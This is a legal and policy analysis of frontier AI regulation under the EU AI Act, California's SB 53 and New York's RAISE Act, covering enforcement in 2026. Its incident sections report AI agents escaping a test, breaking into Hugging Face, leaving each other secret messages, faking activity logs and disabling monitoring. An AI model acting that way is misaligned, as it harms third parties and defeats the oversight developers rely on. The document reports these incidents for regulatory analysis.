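Under Article 111, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company released one model in July 2025 and a similar one that September, the Commission could fine it over the second from August 2026, but over the first only from August 2027. Under the guidelines, a provider does not have to retrain an older model to comply. If it cannot reconstruct some information about the training data, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it must say so and justify the omission.

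The Digital Omnibus did not change this mechanism. The Commission's online edition of the Act, current as of 27 July 2026, marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and it has no marks in Articles 51, 52, 53 or 101. The consolidated text of Article 55 on codes of practice and alternative means of compliance, quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, has the same wording as in 2024. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

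### What the Commission can do to a provider

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents and information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an intermediate option, similar to one in EU competition law, in which a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

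The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for providers with a turnover below 500 million euros. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a required measure, or refuses access to a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

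The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where these are not enough. The Commission had held such dialogues throughout the year before it could fine anyone. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency had both argued for strong enforcement.

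Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can also start a case by reporting suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A startup that depends on a large laboratory's model could use the channel if the laboratory withheld the required documentation.

### The first requests for information

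The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative, and says the AI Office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare.

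It is not fully clear how binding these requests were. They were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false answer, and only a request made by formal decision compels a reply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission distinguishes between the same two forms under the AI Act. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under the Act's information power. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said in June that requests would become mandatory in August. A company that ignored the letter would have taken a considerable risk, and Virkkunen said in November that all the recipients had replied.

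### The agent incidents

The Commission soon turned to a series of security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the news was public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext.

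On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned its power to recall models in connection with specific incidents.

A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which may overstate what the Commission was doing. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission wanted information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and had not established any infringement or imposed any penalty. The August letters covered much the same subjects. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, meeting journalists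 in Lisbon in November, still described requests for information as the first step and said the Commission could also open an investigation.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The companies had been filing incident reports, but Virkkunen said these were incomplete. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This seriously weakens the reporting duty, since a five-day deadline has little effect if a company has not noticed the breach.

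### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

To fine anyone over these incidents, the Commission would first have to show that the Act applied to them. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

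The text gives the Commission's reading some support. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. The lawyers can reply that a company only becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so none of these duties can bind it over a model it never released. Both readings are plausible, but the Commission's is harder to reconcile with the plain wording of Article 2.

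The answer may differ between models, because the exemption for work before release would not cover a company's tests of a model it already sold in Europe. The Commission therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to ask which models were involved.

### Checking what providers report

Much of this system depends on what companies tell the Commission, because they estimate their own training compute, define their own risk tiers and report their own incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

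To check compliance, the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work and opened a tool for whistleblowers. But Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

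## What does California require above 10^26 operations?

California requires every developer above 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about each new model, report certain serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of danger. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow its own safety rules. State officials do not approve models before release, and the law sets no maximum level of risk.

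California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The state Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, signed it on 29 September, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The law adopts key elements of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

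### Two tiers of developer

Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
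|---|---|---|
| Report at each release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of its risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| Misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Also none about whether it follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
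| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Must publish and follow one |
| Risk from internal use | No regular summaries | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

For example, a startup with revenue of $40 million might train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident, but it would not need a framework. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. The act has no transition period, so the startup would need a published framework from that day.

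### The framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
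3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
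9. organising its internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The act requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for the approach. The company sets its own thresholds, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do with their risk tiers. It must also explain how it uses outside evaluators, but the act, unlike the Code, has no general requirement to use them.

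The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Under SB 53, a company that did this would have to publish its reasons, but would then only have to follow the weaker version.

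### Reports on models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put all this in a larger document, such as the system cards that AI companies already publish with new models.

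Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A model used only by the developer's own staff therefore needs no transparency report.

Summaries of internal-use risk partly fill this gap. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule. Developers submit these summaries and incident reports through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also report incidents there.

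Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their framework. Neither rule covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from published documents. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed.

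### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

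- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available from sources other than foundation models, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

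Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must meet the conditions on both scale and conduct, so a possible cyberattack qualifies only if it threatens harm on the scale described above. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists the conditions as alternatives, which would make the risk of any unsupervised cyberattack catastrophic.

The act then defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

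1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

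A frontier developer must report any such incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency's reporting form must ask for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

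These reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for such a report or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows a breach or danger of this kind. Employees can sue, and a court can order the developer to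 stop retaliating while the case continues.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employee reports. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety responsibilities probably does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who don't qualify if they report a violation of SB 53, but the engineer's position is weaker if he warns of a danger that breaks no rule.

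### Penalties

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act. A large frontier developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a prohibited statement or fails to publish or submit a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, far below the EU's 3 percent.

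SB 53's penalty section names only large frontier developers, and the law firm O'Melveny reads it that way. A smaller frontier developer therefore has duties under the act but faces no state penalty under it for ignoring them, although its employees can still sue over retaliation. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), another law firm's summary, however, describes the penalty as applying to any developer that does not comply.

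The penalty section also does not authorise a court to block a release or order safer testing, but other California laws allow such orders, and SB 53 leaves those laws in force.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow the incident definitions are. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that a test would show their full ability. The models reached the internet through OpenAI's research network and chose Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers to the test there. An independent investigation by METR, described by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents joined the attack.

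The analysis below assumes that at least one of the models had used more than 10^26 operations. One of the models was unreleased, but that would not exempt OpenAI, because the duty to report covers all of a developer's frontier models and the state's form must cover internal use.

Two of the four definitions, those for loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, require death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so the incident meets neither definition, whatever the agents reached inside Hugging Face.

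The agents' conduct fits the definition based on catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But nothing public suggests that they caused more than $1 billion in property damage, so the harm was too small for a catastrophic risk to have materialised.

Only the definition for deceptive models could apply. Faked logs and hidden messages look like deceptive techniques against OpenAI's monitoring, so whether the definition applies depends on its other two conditions.

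The statute's exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore overstates the exclusion. KQED itself drew the same distinction, noting that nobody told the models to leave the test environment. OpenAI could reply that a test of unrestricted hacking invites models to get around security, including OpenAI's own, but deceiving the people who run a test is not part of hacking the assigned target.

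The condition on catastrophic risk is harder to settle. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers caused limited damage, far below the scale the act describes. The state could answer that a much larger attack becomes more likely when hundreds of agents attack another company without instructions. The act sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The state's argument seems at least as strong, because unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

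State officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings about the faked logs only in late August, so Snow may not have known of the strongest evidence for deception. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not address the deception definition.

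No report to the state under SB 53 is publicly known. One could exist, because the reports are confidential, but Snow's statement makes that unlikely. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and a spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. If the deception definition applied, the 15-day deadline was 5 August at the latest.

Behaviour that OpenAI disclosed later may fit the definition better. In early October the company reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary internal use, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that their behaviour demonstrated a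 materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Compliance in the first year

There is little evidence of compliance. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the act mainly made an existing practice mandatory. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outsiders can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but they cannot see the summaries of internal risk or easily check whether a company follows its own rules.

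In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that the dispute was about whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI could not rule this out, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

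The allegation shows a weakness in holding companies to rules they write themselves. A company can use ambiguous wording in its framework as a defence, and a regulator must then work out what the company promised before deciding whether it broke that promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no penalty under SB 53 over the release is publicly known.

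### The attorney general's lawsuit

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the start of October, served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

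Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms a community or a considerable number of people, but mentions none under SB 53.

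The choice of laws may reflect the limits of SB 53. The state's own agency had said that the hack did not require a report, and the act's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the total under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how many violations the court counts.

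SB 53 might still have supported part of the case. It bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Bonta alleged that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices. He would have had to show that those statements concerned catastrophic risk as the act defines it, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices generally.

OpenAI reported to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which agents had escaped its control during tests, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. The cases varied in seriousness, and not all were cyberattacks. The figure suggests that developers encounter many failures that never become critical safety incidents under SB 53. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues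 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims by late November.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

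OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic supported the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as the first such request from a major AI laboratory.

OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The first proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring proof of injury or a billion dollars in damage.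 But OpenAI's published wording does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive is plausible because monitoring costs smaller developers proportionally more, but legislators could limit the duty to large frontier developers, as they did with the framework.

The request came ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes no change to SB 53 among the new laws, so the act seems not to have been amended in 2026. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

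In September Newsom signed two separate laws on independent audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing AI systems and models against state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. As CBS describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but the Illinois act will.

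*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state should let them design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. It concedes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and needs more information about serious incidents.

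SB 53 itself provides little of the checking that this approach calls for. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no power under the act to demand documents or test a model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that requirements for outside audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

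## What did New York enact, and what did the 2026 amendment change?

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, but developers will have to follow a less strict version. The original text barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, copies most of California's SB 53 and has no such ban. It applies from 1 January 2027.

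### Signed first, amended later

The bill passed the state Senate on 12 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to scale it back. According to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025), she eventually agreed to sign the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year.

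New York calls such a second bill a chapter amendment. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, notes that no rule requires the legislature to pass the changes once the governor has signed the original bill, but that no legislature has gone back on such a deal. Hochul had demanded changes to about one in seven of the bills that reached her.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk says she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes. That condition was political, because her signature made the bill law whatever the legislature did next. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York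 Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

So neither the governor nor the legislature's leaders intended the text that was law on 31 December 2025 to apply. Read literally, it applied for a few days. The first bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but became law eight days too late. Developers probably paid little attention, because law firms had been telling them since December to prepare for 2027.

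The deal also made the law hard to report accurately. The governor's press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gave maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill she signed that day set them at $10 million and $30 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a legal analysis from the time, warned of the mismatch but predicted that the final law would keep several parts of the signed bill that the legislature later dropped.

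### The two texts side by side

The table's middle column follows the first bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the right-hand column follows the amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

| Subject | Text signed in December 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost, or a distilled copy of such a model that cost more than $5 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations |
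| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Ban based on risk | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Independent audit | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
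| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services for registration |

Published summaries differ on some of these rows. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual independent audit among the duties in the December law, but the signed bill doesn't include one. This requirement may come from an earlier draft, since the Senate revised the bill twice before it passed. Another bill on the New York State Senate's website would add a yearly check by an outside verifier to the amended law.

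The amendment removed the cost test that had accompanied the computing threshold. The first bill already set that threshold at 10^26 operations, although the Wiley summary lists it among the amendment's additions. Had the cost test stayed, the effective threshold would have kept rising as computing prices fell. At the early-2024 prices that Jack Clark assumed, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $69 million with no allowance for failures, and the first bill counted only the final training run. If prices have halved since then, a model trained in spring 2026 would have needed almost 3 × 10^26 operations to reach the test's $100 million.

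The change from spending to revenue affects young companies most. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent $400 million on a training run and earned only $50 million a year would have had every duty under the first text. Under the amended act it has only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer, with no penalty under the act for ignoring them, as in California. A developer that passed 10^26 operations for $60 million had no duties under the first text but now has these lighter ones.

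The amendment also dropped the clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one. The original text treated a distilled model as a frontier model even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Because the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models, the clause would mainly have covered the cheaper versions that large laboratories make of their own models. It would not have stopped a newcomer from copying a rival's model for $6 million.

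### The ban on unreasonable risk

Section 1421 of the first text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's model. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that no human meaningfully controlled and that would be a crime if a person did it.

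This was an outcome standard, so a developer could break the law even if it followed its own protocol. But the bill did not define "unreasonable". For example, a company might find that its model could help a chemist make a nerve agent, and release the model with a filter that blocked 99 percent of such requests. The attorney general could argue that the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the company could answer that the chemist would learn as much from a textbook. A judge would have had to decide without a numerical limit or any precedent involving a frontier model.

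The ban also covered some unreleased models. The original text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation and compliance with the law. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to run its accounts would have been deploying it. Under the amended act, as in California, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

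The amendment replaced the whole article, and the new one has no equivalent of the ban or of the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place against the same risk. Under the first text, the attorney general could have sought an injunction, so a judge might have stopped a release. The amended act provides only for financial penalties, although other laws still apply. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without registering, but that condition does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

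Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a lawyer, Borgia, who sees many similarities between the old protocol and the new framework and thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out the state's access to the documents. The amendment removed the attorney general's right to read the protocol with almost no redactions. It also removed the requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

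The amended act is stricter in a few places. It covers risks to more than 50 people instead of 100 or more, and it expressly requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, whereas the original text only required them to "implement" their protocols.

### Fewer incidents to report

The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but shortened the list of events that developers must report. The original text covered critical harm and four other kinds of safety incident: a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. Developers had to report these four kinds only if the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was hurt.

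OpenAI's agents did something close to the first kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the original text, OpenAI could not have relied on the fact that the break-in happened during an evaluation, and the state would not have had to prove deception, though it would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's definitions, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York as in California, and the shorter deadline would not help if the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

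### Reasons for the change

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was criticizing the bill in general, but the objection best fits the undefined "unreasonable risk". In her press release, she gave a second reason, that building on California's framework would create a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

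Critics had objected to the vagueness before she signed. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill would let the attorney general decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to sue and convince a court. Still, a developer planning a release could not have known what a court would consider unreasonable. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports broader warnings that the law could slow innovation and fragment national policy.

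Senator Andrew Gounardes had defended the first text in June by comparing AI safeguards with seatbelts and airbags. In December he and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, presented the deal as a victory. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says that the act succeeded despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology firms, and Bores said that it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Neither explained in these statements why the ban had to be removed, though they may have preferred a weaker law to a veto.

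The companies' own reasons are harder to establish. The Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large state economies. It also says, citing only hearsay, that both companies, along with Google and Meta, had lobbied against the act for a year. The report adds that representatives of the four companies told a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that they could not promise to automatically block the release of a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

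### Where the final law differs from California's

Another law firm comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law differs mainly in how the state supervises developers, and it lacks the whistleblower provisions that are a substantial part of California's SB 53.

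A frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Once it has such facts, an unfinished investigation doesn't delay the deadline. New York also copied California's requirement to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports the state's guidance that this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

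The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which Hochul's administration has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. DIGIT can adopt regulations to implement the act, a general rulemaking power that SB 53 does not give California's emergency agency. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements. For instance, it could require developers to send it their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. Because the power over additional requirements covers only information, DIGIT probably could not use it to bring back the deployment ban.

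New York also gives DIGIT more control than California gives its regulator over when developers submit their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. Under California's law, a developer can use a different schedule by notifying the state, but in New York DIGIT must agree to it.

Large frontier developers must also register, a requirement that Illinois later adopted. The codified section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires much the same disclosure statement as Illinois does, but developers normally renew it every two years instead of every year. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50 percent or more, so a privately held company with several large investors will usually disclose more than a listed competitor.

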